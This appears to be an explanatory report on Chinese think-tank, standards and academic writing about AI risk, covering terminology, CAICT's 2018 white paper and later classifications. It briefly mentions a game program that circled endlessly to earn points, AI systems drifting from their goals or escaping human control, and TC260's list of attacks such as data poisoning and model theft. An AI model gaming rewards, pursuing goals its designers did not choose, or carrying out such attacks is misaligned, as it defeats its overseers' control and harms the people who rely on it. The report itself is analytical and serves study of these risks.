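# Chinese think tank and academic work on AI risk, from the 2010s to the early 2020s

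## What did "AI risk" mean in Chinese writing, and who wrote about it?

Chinese research on the risks of artificial intelligence grew from a handful of articles around 2015 into a sizeable literature by the early 2020s. Contributors included ministry research institutes, standards bodies, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and historians of science. Most wrote about near-term dangers, such as attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, leaks of personal data, unemployment, and propaganda or disorder that might threaten the state. A smaller number asked whether people could lose control of very capable machines, and whether humanity would survive if they did.

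The phrase "AI risk" (人工智能风险) covered all of these. Wang Yanyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences surveyed the field in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk", 2020). Wang defined AI risk as either real harm that AI does to the life, work, health or legitimate interests of people, groups, countries or humanity, or a major threat that it poses to the survival of human society. He complained that his Chinese colleagues kept confusing risk with ethics, and that most of them covered only data, algorithms and information security or looked at a single field.

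### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The sentence 这辆自动驾驶汽车不安全, "this self-driving car is not *anquan*", can be about safety, meaning that the car may hurt someone, for example because its camera misses a pedestrian in bad light even though no part has broken. It can also be about security, meaning that someone may break into the car remotely or corrupt the data it learns from. The safety problem calls for hazard analysis and road tests, while the security problem calls for access controls and a study of likely attackers.

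Zhao Xingyu (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. The word *anquan* covers both, and one accident can involve both. In Zhao's example, engineers argue that their car has a remedy for every hazard they have identified, but an attacker gets past the signature check on wireless updates and changes a threshold in the car's perception software. The safety argument fails because of a security hole, yet reviewers who record both as "*anquan* problems" may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete. Zhao wants engineers to write *anbao* (安保, roughly "guarding") for security, without renaming existing laws and standards. The proposal dates from May 2026, so the ambiguity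 of the 2010s had not been resolved by then.

*Anquan* also covers political concerns that neither English word covers in discussions of AI. Zhu Shiqiang and Wang Yongheng (2021), in *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究* (on AI and "content security"), defined content security as both protecting information and ensuring that it meets political, legal and moral requirements. By that definition, a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Chinese history has an *anquan* defect, even if nobody has hacked it or been physically harmed. This usage has since become part of official rules. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and put violations of "core socialist values" first in a list of 31 risks.

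All this makes Chinese reports hard to compare with English ones. A report with "AI *anquan*" in its title may cover hacking and censorship and never mention runaway systems, so counting such titles measures very little. Readers can also overlook a relevant paper because its English title says "security". In 2021, a group of engineers wrote about machines that might turn against their makers and used "security risks" in their English title, where an English-speaking researcher would almost certainly have written "safety".

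Translators and Chinese drafters sometimes disagree over whether to use "safety" or "security" in English. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, gave one of its documents an English title beginning "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published its translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with sabotage. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't settle the meaning.

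### Strong AI, AGI and loss of control

Two Chinese terms correspond to the English "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a system able to do most intellectual tasks that humans can do. One of them, 通用人工智能, is a nearly literal equivalent. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed it, and that writers use it interchangeably with the English term in thousands of Chinese documents.

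The other term is 强人工智能, "strong AI", which was the usual one in the risk literature before ChatGPT and comes with more assumptions. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), by the engineers Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, uses "strong AI" in its Chinese title and "Artificial General Intelligence" in its English one. It first defines strong AI as one system that handles every kind of intelligent behaviour, whereas weak AI needs a new system for each. A machine could fit that definition without being conscious, but the paper adds that AGI stresses the existence of consciousness, along with values and a worldview, and may become a kind of "machine with a soul".

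A scholar who calls strong AI impossible may be rejecting only conscious machines. Wang, for example, distinguishes two kinds of strong AI. His "strong AI 1" becomes conscious at some moment and sets out to control people. He considers this unachievable and more a philosophical idea than a scientific one, citing the neuroscientist Pu Muming on how little brain research can explain about consciousness. "Strong AI 2" only has to change its goals or form new ones and then act on them, and he thinks this is possible.

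Others avoided the word "strong". Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, distinguished "specialized" from "general" AI mainly by ability. He told national legislators that machines had overtaken people at some single tasks but remained very weak at abstraction and reasoning, and that general AI was still in its starting phase.

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) was even vaguer. In December 2025 the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS) published an entry on the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*. The military lawyer Li Qiang, who wrote the entry, reported that Chinese literature did not define the term for AI and that people generally understood it as the opposite of control. He wrote that it can mean either that a machine stops working according to its rules or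 human wishes, or that people lose the ability to steer and manage it. Under his own definition, control is lost if the system fails to pursue the goals people intended or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

The first half of that definition is very broad, since any badly specified program meets it. Li also counts as loss of control the case of terrorists who learn from a model how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the model works as its user intends, and the loss of control is over the knowledge it provides.

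Li's claim that no definition existed is a little too strong. Wang had offered one in 2020, writing that an AI system able to learn may, without effective supervision, drift from its original goal and behave in unexpected ways. But Wang's examples support Li's larger point that the meaning had never settled. They include an industrial robot that crushed a technician in Germany in 2015, a program that circled endlessly in a boat-racing game because circling earned points, the American stock market crash of May 2010, and the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in Ethiopia. Several of these were grave, but none involved a machine permanently escaping human authority. Readers can tell only from the examples in a text of the period whether the writer used *shikong* to mean a factory accident or human extinction.

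The Tsinghua glossary came out of an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security that CISS runs with the Brookings Institution in Washington. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), each side proposed 20 risk terms at the February 2025 round, and the two compared definitions for nine. An earlier CISS list, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), already defined "controllability" as requiring that people can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what an AI system does. This definition is much more exact than any Li found for the opposite term.

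### Who wrote, and for whom

Two institutes of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology produced many of the official reports. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), studies new technologies for the ministry and publishes its views for officials and industry. Rogier Creemers and Rebecca Arcesati write in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024) that such state-adjacent experts follow a pattern of explaining the technology, weighing its benefits and risks, and recommending what regulators should do. CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with a research arm of the online retailer JD.com, fits this pattern well. It recommended, among other things, new legislation and commercial insurance for AI, which CAICT could not provide itself.

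The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) does preparatory work for technical standards. CSET, which translated CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018), describes the institute as a think tank subordinate to the same ministry. More than 30 academic and industry organisations worked on the paper under CESI's oversight, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of excerpts from it, so its views on risk are those of a large group.

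TC260 has a different chain of command. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, and writes rules that companies can follow and inspectors can check. In practice, though, its documents involve the same contributors. The 2024 document lists CESI as its first drafter, followed by universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's cloud business. It is often impossible to tell whether a sentence in such a text expresses the view of government, scholars or industry.

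The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering answer directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. They do or organise research and advise the leadership. Tan was deputy secretary-general of the Academy of Sciences when he lectured the standing committee of the national legislature on AI in 2018. He spoke of an "angel camp" and a "devil camp" in the debate over AI, and listed loss of control over security among possible social problems. The Academy of Engineering funded the paper by Liu and colleagues through a consulting project on AI *anquan* and "independent and controllable" development, a stock phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

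State-backed laboratories mainly do technical research. The best known in Beijing is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that began work in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. Its part in the debate over extreme risk is clearest after the period this report covers. Sheehan reports that in June 2023 it hosted a full-day forum on the safety of the most advanced systems. The Shanghai laboratory has since published policy papers alongside its technical work.

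University centres answer to their universities, and some exist largely for unofficial diplomacy. CISS drew the working group for its glossary from several universities and the National University of Defense Technology, and added two retired senior colonels. The group's makeup helps explain why well over half of the glossary's 2024 list concerns weapons, drones and military command.

Philosophers, historians and lawyers wrote mostly as individual scholars, for journals, and had more freedom to speculate, though they still depended on state employers and state grants. Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major technological risks and the crisis of human security"), argued that every defence against catastrophic technology had serious weaknesses. His article appeared in the same journal issue as Wang's, the same project funded both, and the two men worked at the same institute for the history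 of science. The articles should therefore not count as two independent signs of alarm.

Companies answer to their owners and need regulators' permission to operate. They appear in this literature mainly as co-authors and members of drafting groups. Sheehan observes that Chinese executives are less eager and less able than American executives to shape public debate on AI policy, and that academics fill the government's advisory bodies instead.

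### White papers, standards, laws and articles

The weight of a statement about risk depends on the kind of document it appears in. The national legislature passes laws, and agencies and courts enforce them. A State Council plan sets goals and assigns tasks to ministries, but does not by itself create duties for private companies. A white paper (白皮书) from CAICT or CESI has no legal force. It collects facts and advice that its publisher hopes a ministry will act on. In the preface to its 2021 paper, CAICT invites readers to correct the paper's deficiencies.

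Standards are much more specific than white papers, which might contain only a general warning that bad training data is dangerous. In a 2024 document, TC260 told companies not to collect training text from a source if more than 5 percent of it was "illegal and unhealthy information". The document was formally only technical, but TC260 wrote it to support existing government rules on generative AI. It had practical force that no white paper had, because companies were told to assess their services against it and submit the results when they registered with the authorities.

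Some journal articles are in effect advice to the government, even though an article represents only its authors' views. Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu wrote *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (2021), on the ethics of AI, with funding from the Academy of Sciences, and ended it with recommendations on education, regulation and international cooperation. The article by Liu and colleagues came out of the consulting project just mentioned. Its co-author Gao Wen, a computer scientist, had already lectured to the country's top leaders.

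### From scattered articles to a burst of reports

Little Chinese writing on AI risk appeared around 2015 and 2016. In a January 2015 newspaper article, Huang Tiejun, who later co-wrote a paper with Liu and Gao, asked whether humans could build a "super brain".

The State Council gave AI risk official standing in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, released on 20 July 2017. The plan is mainly about growth, and its aim is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Risks take up one paragraph near the start and a few passages towards the end. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council lists changes in employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations and norms. It calls for a system of AI security supervision and evaluation that would look first at jobs and, in the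 longer term, at social ethics. It also promises to support think tanks that study major questions about AI.

That list does not mention extinction. The closest thing is a call to study "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which the plan does not define, as a problem common to all countries. Three years later, Wang used the same word, *yihua*, for machines whose goals have departed from their original design. The phrase may have meant something similar in 2017, but its undefined use in the plan is weak evidence of that.

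On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, its only one on the subject before 2025. At these sessions, which CSET (2025) says take place roughly every six weeks, an outside expert lectures and then Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, speaks. The lecturer this time was Gao Wen. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official news report, most of Xi's speech is about developing AI faster. Towards the end he calls for stronger analysis and prevention of AI's potential risks, so that AI will be "secure, reliable, and controllable". DigiChina's translators had used "safe" instead of "secure" in a nearly identical phrase in the 2017 plan. It is unclear from the Chinese wording which of the two the leadership meant, and analysts still disagree about how to read such statements.

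The wave of reports was already under way before the session. CESI's standardization white paper had come out that January, nine months earlier. Xi's sentence gave later authors something to cite, and CAICT quoted it in the opening paragraph of its 2021 paper. By then the literature had grown quickly. The main national working group on AI standards published an analysis of ethical risks in April 2019, and an *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* followed in October. When Wang reviewed Chinese academic work on AI risk in the summer of 2020, he cited nine articles, two from 2019 and seven from 2020, on subjects from crime to ideology to national security. He put CAICT's 2018 AI security white paper first among the reports by Chinese institutes.

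## What did the 2018 CAICT white paper say?

The CAICT white paper, which Wang put first among reports by Chinese institutes, came out on 18 September 2018, six weeks before the Politburo session on AI. The reference list of a later Chinese book, *人工智能安全* ("AI security"), lists it as 人工智能安全白皮书 (*AI Security White Paper*), by CAICT's Security Research Institute. In February 2019 DigiChina published an English translation of most of the first chapter, which classifies the risks, and of the fifth, which makes recommendations.

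No single Chinese regulator was responsible for AI at the time. In *Online Symposium* (2019), a set of expert responses to the white paper, Paul Triolo and Charlotte Stix wrote that it appeared when government bodies were increasingly competing to lead AI governance, and that CAICT's responsibilities were mainly in information and communications technology. This probably explains why the white paper's classification starts with networks and data before turning to jobs, injuries and weapons. CAICT published another report on AI security governance in January 2026.

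### Risks, uses and management

CAICT thought the AI of 2018 was dangerous both because people could use it maliciously and because the technology was immature, since its algorithms depended heavily on data and nobody could fully explain them. But CAICT also expected AI to strengthen defences against hackers and to help the authorities foresee trouble. The white paper therefore gives AI security three tasks, which match the three "dimensions" of its framework in DigiChina's translation: reducing the risks (security risks), promoting the use of AI in cybersecurity and public safety (security applications), and building a system for managing both (security management).

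The definition of AI security is unusually broad. It covers both an engineer who tests a surveillance camera for faults and the police force that installs the camera. Most English-language definitions of AI safety would cover only the engineer.

### The six categories of risk

Four of the six categories concern cyberspace. CAICT named them briefly in the first chapter of the 2018 paper and published fuller examples eleven months later in *人工智能数据安全白皮书* ("AI Data Security White Paper", 2019), which builds on the same framework.

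Cybersecurity risks include weaknesses in network infrastructure and in learning frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build AI models. They also include backdoors and the wider damage attackers can do with AI. For example, the 2019 paper reports that security teams at the Chinese companies 360 and Tencent had repeatedly found holes in the frameworks TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch that could let an attacker alter or steal data.

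Data security risks include biased training data, unauthorised tampering with data, and leaks of private information. CAICT's example of bias is that data from the Chinese internet mostly reflect young and middle-aged users in richer regions, and miss many people who are old, poor or live in remote areas. Its example of a leak is a facial recognition company that exposed records on more than 2.5 million people in February 2019, including identity card details, face images and locations.

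Algorithmic security risks come from how a system is designed and how it makes decisions. The white paper mentions defective models and "black boxes", systems whose reasoning people cannot follow.

Information security risks, in the white paper, are mostly about content. CAICT uses the term to cover the use of AI to spread information and the content that smart products put out, whereas an English reader would expect "information security" to mean protecting data from theft. The category is close to the "content security" that Zhu and Wang defined in 2021.

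The two remaining categories are societal security and national security. Societal security covers structural unemployment (lasting job losses when workers' skills no longer match demand), damage to ethics, and harm to personal safety. In DigiChina's English translation, unemployment seems to be the cause of the other two harms, but CAICT more likely meant to list them separately. National security covers threats to the military and the political system from AI's use in military operations and its influence on public opinion.

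CAICT cites Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target political advertising at voters, as an example of political influence. It states as fact that the company affected the course of the 2016 American election and the Brexit vote. This claim is too strong, because nobody has shown that the company's advertising changed either result.

### How cyberspace risks reach society and the state

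CAICT uses a single argument to derive the societal and national categories from the cyberspace ones. It argues that AI is merging with the real economy, so risks in cyberspace will pass more directly to society, the economy and national politics. This is plausible for many cases. A fault in software that recommends films does little harm, but a fault in similar software that steers a car or assesses a loan can injure a pedestrian or deny someone credit.

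The argument doesn't work for unemployment, though, which is CAICT's leading example of a societal risk. Suppose a warehouse buys a packing robot that has no security holes, was trained on good data and makes decisions that anyone can understand. The packers still lose their jobs, and more of them do the better the robot works, even though none of the four cyberspace risks has occurred. An accurate enemy weapon likewise threatens national security by working properly. CAICT was right to list these harms, but they do not follow from its scheme.

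The cyberspace categories mostly describe where a problem starts, while the societal and national ones describe who suffers from it, so a serious incident should fall into at least two categories.

### Two cases: a forged video and a fatal crash

CAICT discussed forged video at length. The 2019 paper explains that a system can learn from recordings of a person and then generate convincing false ones, and that newer versions imitate voice and gestures as well as faces. CAICT expects three kinds of damage. Forgers could get past face and voice checks, which would help them attack computer systems. They could blackmail people or fabricate evidence, until people stopped trusting recordings. Hostile forces at home or abroad could also provoke unrest by forging news footage of political leaders that ordinary viewers would believe.

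The second case is a real accident from March 2018, six months before the white paper, in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the findings of the American investigation suggested that Uber had programmed the software to ignore jaywalkers, so it failed to classify the victim properly.

CAICT did not classify either case under all six headings. The table applies its 2018 definitions to both.

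| Category | Forged video of an official | Driverless car kills a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes, if the forger also uses it to pass a face or voice check | Only if someone broke into the car's systems |
| Data | Yes, if the forger used leaked private recordings | Yes, if the training data lacked similar scenes or someone had tampered with them |
| Algorithmic | Hardly, since the model does what its user wants | Yes, the design made no proper allowance for jaywalkers |
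| Information (content) | Yes, this is the main category | No |
| Societal | Yes, through fraud, blackmail and loss of trust | Yes, through the death |
| National | Yes, if it causes unrest or discredits the leadership | No |

The forged video can fall into five categories, but the algorithmic one hardly applies because the model that made the video has no defect. A better model would make the forgery more dangerous. Testing models for errors, a large part of what CAICT recommends, would therefore do little about forged video.

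The crash is harder to classify. CAICT put a similar accident under data security, although it looks like a design fault and so also seems to fit under "algorithmic". In that accident, a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky, and someone died. According to CAICT, systems cope badly with unfamiliar scenes when people have labelled too few examples, or when the test data are too similar to the training data. That is reasonable, but this weakness is also a defect in the model. Elsewhere in the paper, CAICT notes that an attacker could cause a traffic accident by corrupting the training data. Identical crashes could therefore be a data risk, an algorithmic risk or the result of sabotage, and each would need a different remedy.

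This overlap does not hurt a reviewer who uses the six categories as a checklist, and it may help by prompting more questions. It matters if someone counts risks by category, or uses the number of entries to judge which kind CAICT thought most serious. The translated chapters do not rank the categories or estimate how likely any of the harms are.

### Censorship as a security application

The second dimension consists of six uses of AI that CAICT considers beneficial. Four are detecting intrusions and malware, classifying data and tracing leaks, giving early warning in physical security systems, and assessing credit and other financial risks. The other two are information censorship and public opinion monitoring. CAICT says AI would help people quickly review large amounts of expression and harmful online content. It says AI would also help the state follow public opinion online, which would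 improve "social governance" and protect national security.

CAICT presents censorship and monitoring in the same tone as malware detection, without reservation. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security pointed out in the symposium that the Chinese system interprets "harmful" content broadly and that social governance often involves coercion. Much of the filtered material is more ordinary. CAICT's 2019 paper reports that Baidu dealt with 14.54 billion harmful items in the first half of 2018, of which 51 percent were pornographic and nearly 17 percent concerned gambling. These figures don't show how much of the rest was political.

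CAICT also had a practical interest in the technology, having built its own detector for pornography, terrorism, violence and other illegal content by 2019. It reported that the detector was more than 97 percent accurate and 110 times as fast as older methods. In the same passage, it praised an Alibaba system that judges whether news is credible, partly by comparing it with an authoritative knowledge base. That system was 81 percent accurate in certain settings, but CAICT did not discuss what happens to true reports that such a system marks as rumours.

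In the white paper's framework, AI can endanger the political system by influencing public opinion and protect it by monitoring public opinion. These positions are consistent if the aim is political stability, which is how Rui Zhong of the Wilson Center read the paper in the symposium. She expected the authorities to follow it with detailed content rules, particularly for AI tools open to the public. The later chatbot standards, which include tests for "core socialist values", are close to what she predicted.

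Credit scoring also appears as both a benefit and a risk. The white paper recommends using AI to make credit evaluation more accurate, while the 2019 paper warns that an American system had wrongly marked down immigrants who spoke poor English. In this case, CAICT did recognise that a beneficial use could itself create a risk.

### Six management measures and eight groups of recommendations

The third dimension is management, for which CAICT lists six kinds of measure: laws and policies, standards, technical tools for monitoring and emergency response, security assessments, trained staff, and a "controllable ecology". CAICT uses "controllable" to mean that China should remove bottlenecks in its AI industry and that the industry should become better at guiding itself, rather than to refer to controlling a machine.

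The last chapter turns these measures into eight groups of recommendations. At the start, CAICT gives priority to faster innovation, which it calls the "main line", and treats legal and ethical standards as a safeguard. The first group therefore aims to end China's dependence on foreign technology, which CAICT calls the "stranglehold" problem. CAICT describes the country's AI industry as an inverted triangle, strong in applications and weak in foundations, and asks for national projects on sensors, chips and basic algorithms. It then asks for more research on AI security, which it says lags behind research on applications, and proposes platforms on which engineers can practise attacking and defending AI systems.

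The second group concerns law and ethics. CAICT asks for a personal information protection law that draws on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and for rules on who is liable when an AI product causes harm. In the Uber case, such rules would have to divide responsibility among those who designed, made, sold and used the car. CAICT also wants universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics centres under government guidance.

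Maarten Van Horenbeeck, a cybersecurity fellow at the think tank New America, wrote in the symposium that the framework mostly avoids privacy and individual rights, and mentions privacy only in connection with leaks. That is a fair description of the six risk categories, but the recommendations go further. They would protect users' right to know and prevent excessive use of personal data. However, they are directed at companies and other data processors, and the translated chapters propose no limit on the state's own monitoring. Van Horenbeeck's broader criticism, that CAICT never asks which uses of AI are acceptable, therefore still applies.

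The third and fourth groups deal with supervision and testing. CAICT suggests trial supervision of recommendation systems, self-driving cars, service robots and smart homes, while leaving the industries "space to mature". It wants companies to discipline themselves, but also more government supervision. For testing, it proposes technical standards for training algorithms and decision models, shared collections of test samples, and a public platform to test and certify products.

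In the fifth group, CAICT asks AI companies to work with cybersecurity firms, which have databases of vulnerabilities and past incidents, and with public security firms. The aims of working with public security firms include surveillance, data investigation and "public opinion management". In the sixth group, CAICT recommends that universities open more AI courses and that companies recruit abroad, including by buying foreign firms to obtain their teams. To limit unemployment, it recommends lifelong training. It also says universities and vocational schools should gradually shrink or even abolish courses for jobs that machines can do, to prevent "graduation into unemployment". This would require officials to predict correctly which jobs will disappear, and CAICT does not explain how they could.

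The seventh group of recommendations covers international research, participation in standards bodies and regular talks between governments. In the eighth, CAICT asks for public education about AI-assisted fraud and privacy. It also asks for "guidance of public opinion" after accidents with immature products such as self-driving cars, to reduce anxiety and give the industry a relaxed environment. The education could help potential victims, but reassuring the public after a crash mainly helps the manufacturer and, if it works too well, removes some of the pressure to find the cause.

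### Asilomar, human values and general intelligence

One link between the white paper and the international debate on advanced AI is its reference to the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 that came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The white paper cites them, along with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, to show that people have long worried about the security and ethics of AI. It mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among those involved.

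The second is a sentence in the recommendations on ethics, where CAICT asks for AI that is more consistent with human values, for countries to avoid an AI arms race, and for the whole of society to share the prosperity that AI creates. All three requests have close counterparts in the Asilomar Principles, so CAICT probably took them from there. The Principles also include planning for catastrophic or existential risks and strict controls on systems that improve themselves, but neither appears in the translated chapters.

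The plea against an arms race is also less even-handed than it looks. Kania, whose response quotes from the untranslated chapters, found that CAICT's discussion of a "new round of arms race" described American and Russian efforts but not the Chinese military's large investments in AI.

The third detail is about general intelligence. In the section on international cooperation, CAICT recommends joint research on new techniques such as brain-like learning and transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. It hopes that this will reduce discrimination and the black-box problem, make AI decisions more robust, and move the field from specialised towards general intelligence. The goal of general intelligence takes up a single clause and comes with no warning, but it shows that CAICT associated more general AI with fewer security problems.

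This follows from the white paper's view that the dangers come from immature technology and malicious people. On that view, technical progress removes the first danger and policing deals with the second. Those who fear loss of control instead expect the danger to grow as machines become more capable. CAICT's account does not obviously cover risk from a competent machine that nobody is misusing.

### Does the paper leave out loss of control?

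The translated chapters have no category for loss of control or human extinction. The nearest entry is harm to personal safety, under societal security. It would cover the Uber crash but does not address whether people could still stop or correct the system that caused it.

DigiChina's translation omits the second, third and fourth chapters, so it cannot show on its own that the whole paper ignored loss of control. But CAICT summarised the 2018 paper at the beginning of its 2019 one, and the summary lists the same risks: network, data, algorithm and information security, with challenges to the country's political, military and social security. The original is therefore very unlikely to have had a seventh category, though the omitted chapters could still contain a sentence or an example about loss of control.

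The passages that Kania quotes from outside the translation are about military power. According to them, AI could create new kinds of strike forces, and intelligent weapons would make control "remote" and strikes more precise. In these passages, people still control the weapons, and the threat is an enemy who has them.

CAICT comes closer in the 2019 paper, where it warns that disguised information could induce autonomous weapons to activate or attack, with "devastating" risk (毁灭性风险). People would then have lost control of a lethal machine, at least for a time. But the cause would be an adversary deceiving the weapon, and CAICT discusses this scenario as a case of contaminated training data.

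## How did other official white papers and standards bodies classify the risks?

In the four years after CAICT published its six categories in 2018, standards bodies, the organisers of a large conference and CAICT itself drew up new lists, and hardly any two had the same headings. Several lists include loss of control, usually as a result of another problem, such as software that nobody can explain.

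### CESI on machines that decide for themselves

CESI published its standardization white paper on 24 January 2018, eight months before CAICT's. CESI (2018) compiled it under the guidance of the Standardization Administration of China to work out which technical standards the country needed. CESI also wanted China to take a leading role in setting standards, and thought quick work could achieve this because China and other countries were starting from about the same point. The paper spends about three of its more than fifty pages on risks, under the headings of safety, ethics and privacy.

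The few pages on risk in DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018) come closer to the debate on loss of control than CAICT's six categories do. CESI begins by noting that an AI system, once started, makes decisions without further instructions from a controller. It adds that these decisions may have unforeseen consequences for humanity, and that even the designers may be unable to predict the risks of their own product.

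CESI then contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which needs expensive infrastructure. Anyone with the right skills can make an AI product on ordinary computers, and outsiders cannot easily track how the program runs or spreads. CESI concludes that traditional controls will not work and that regulators must make sure the technology itself meets ethical requirements. The contrast is still fair for copying and using software, but weaker for building the most capable models, which now takes large data centres of specialised chips.

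CESI next argues that a system's goals depend on its initial settings, so designers must make those goals consistent with the interests and morals of most people. The system should then make relatively safe decisions even in unfamiliar surroundings. English-speaking researchers call this problem alignment. CESI treats it as a matter of choosing the right goals at the start, and does not consider that a system might learn to pursue goals its designers did not choose. Wang Yanyu raised that possibility two years later, when he wrote of systems drifting from their original goals.

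Further on, in its analysis of which standards are needed, CESI calls for regulation and assessment of AI systems that directly affect human safety and life and may threaten humans. This probably refers broadly to systems that could injure people, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, rather than specifically to hostile machines. When CESI explains how standards protect users' safety, its first example is automated driving.

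The two main ethical principles in DigiChina's excerpts are that AI should benefit human welfare and that someone must be liable for what it does. Liability requires people to know how and why a system reached a decision. CESI gives the example of a university that trains an admissions program on its past decisions. If those decisions discriminated against women, the program may do so too, and repeated use could make the bias worse.

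In its pages on privacy, CESI says that AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use citizens' data, and asks for sufficient attention to the harm that departments and their staff could do by misusing it. The translated chapters of CAICT's 2018 paper contain no such warning. CESI also points out that software can use a person's online behaviour to infer facts about friends and colleagues who never gave consent. It therefore considers consent alone insufficient and wants rules on the use of data as well.

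### Data problems and black boxes in 2019

CAICT's data security white paper of August 2019 reorganised part of the 2018 scheme. CAICT divided eleven problems into three groups, according to the part AI plays in each:

- Problems that AI systems face: contaminated training data, abnormal inputs during use, the reconstruction of private data from a finished model, and holes in open-source software.
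- Problems that AI causes: excessive collection of data, bias, misuse of data, automated theft of data, and forged recordings.
- Existing disputes that AI makes worse: who owns data, and illegal transfers of data across borders.

This scheme is tidier than the one from 2018, which mixed the sources of harm with its victims. It also uses a very broad definition of data security. Its misuse category includes 2018 reports that the ride-hailing company Didi and the travel agency Ctrip had charged customers different prices based on their profiles. Its automated theft category includes what CAICT calls China's first AI crime, which police in Zhejiang province solved in 2017. The culprits used a program to read the distorted images that websites use to keep out bots. The program was right more than 95 percent of the time and handled 25.9 billion requests in the three months before the police shut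 it down.

The two disputes in the third group are hardly dangers in the ordinary sense, but *anquan* is broad enough to cover consumer protection, industrial policy and foreign relations. CAICT's complaint about ownership is partly that big companies hoard data, as in the quarrels between Huawei and Tencent and between the delivery firms SF Express and Cainiao, and leave start-ups with nothing to train their systems on. Its main example of a cross-border dispute is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets investigators demand data that companies operating in the United States store abroad. CAICT regards this as a threat to Chinese sovereignty over networks.

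CAICT also criticised Chinese practice, writing that China had concentrated on using AI for security while research and tools for preventing AI's own data risks lagged behind. Its 2018 paper shows the same imbalance, with six approved uses of AI for monitoring and defence.

On 30 August 2019, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai issued legal guidelines with no named authors. WAIC (2019) planned to take up a few issues each year and began with five: algorithms, data, intellectual property, jobs and income, and legal liability. Each topic has a list of risks followed by a "rule of law response". None of the other classifications has intellectual property as a category. Its inclusion here reflects lawyers' interests, such as whether a work made by software can count as original.

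These guidelines refer to loss of control twice. In the passage on algorithms, WAIC says that systems are increasingly learning and evolving on their own, that even their developers struggle to explain their decisions, and that this "will lead to a loss of control over technology". In the passage on data, it warns that an attack or theft could leave a system unusable or even out of control. These match the two senses that CISS distinguished in its glossary six years later: people losing control of a system, and a system departing from its rules.

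The claim about algorithms needs qualification. People can switch off a program they do not understand, just as a patient can stop taking a drug whose mechanism is unknown. Opacity becomes a problem for control when it keeps people from noticing that they ought to intervene, or when stopping the system would do serious damage. The guidelines mention neither condition, but their remedies are sensible: tests of important applications, designs that people can explain, supervision by government and industry, and continuous adjustment of algorithms to human values.

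Under liability, the guidelines list harm from future systems that possess "self-awareness" (自主意识), alongside harm from careless users, malicious users and hackers. They treat AI products as tools in an age of weak AI, so designers, producers, operators and users share liability according to their fault. Hackers are liable for hacking, and insurance covers hazards that nobody could have predicted. If a self-aware machine caused harm and no person was at fault, insurance would be the only source of compensation. The guidelines address who would pay for such harm but do not discuss how to stop a self-aware machine.

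### TC260 and AI as an asset to protect

In October 2019, TC260's working group on big data security finished a more technical white paper on AI security standardization. Its 29 institutional authors included CESI, Tsinghua University, Huawei, Tencent, IBM's Chinese subsidiary and several cybersecurity firms. Cybersecurity clearly influenced the paper's definition of risk, which CSET translates as the possibility that threats use the vulnerability of AI assets to cause incidents or affect the parties involved.

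One experiment that TC260 cites illustrates the definition. Researchers slightly altered a physical stop sign, and a real-time detection system mistook it for a speed limit sign. The asset is the recognition model, the threat is whoever altered the sign, the vulnerability is the model's sensitivity to small changes, and the incident could be a collision. Engineers can use these terms to check a system part by part for what could go wrong and who might exploit it.

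TC260 lists four kinds of attack. Attackers can alter a system's inputs, poison its training data, steal the model by querying it many times and training a copy on the answers, or break into the hardware and software it runs on. TC260 also lists weaknesses in four areas (algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications) and adds abuse of AI as a fifth danger.

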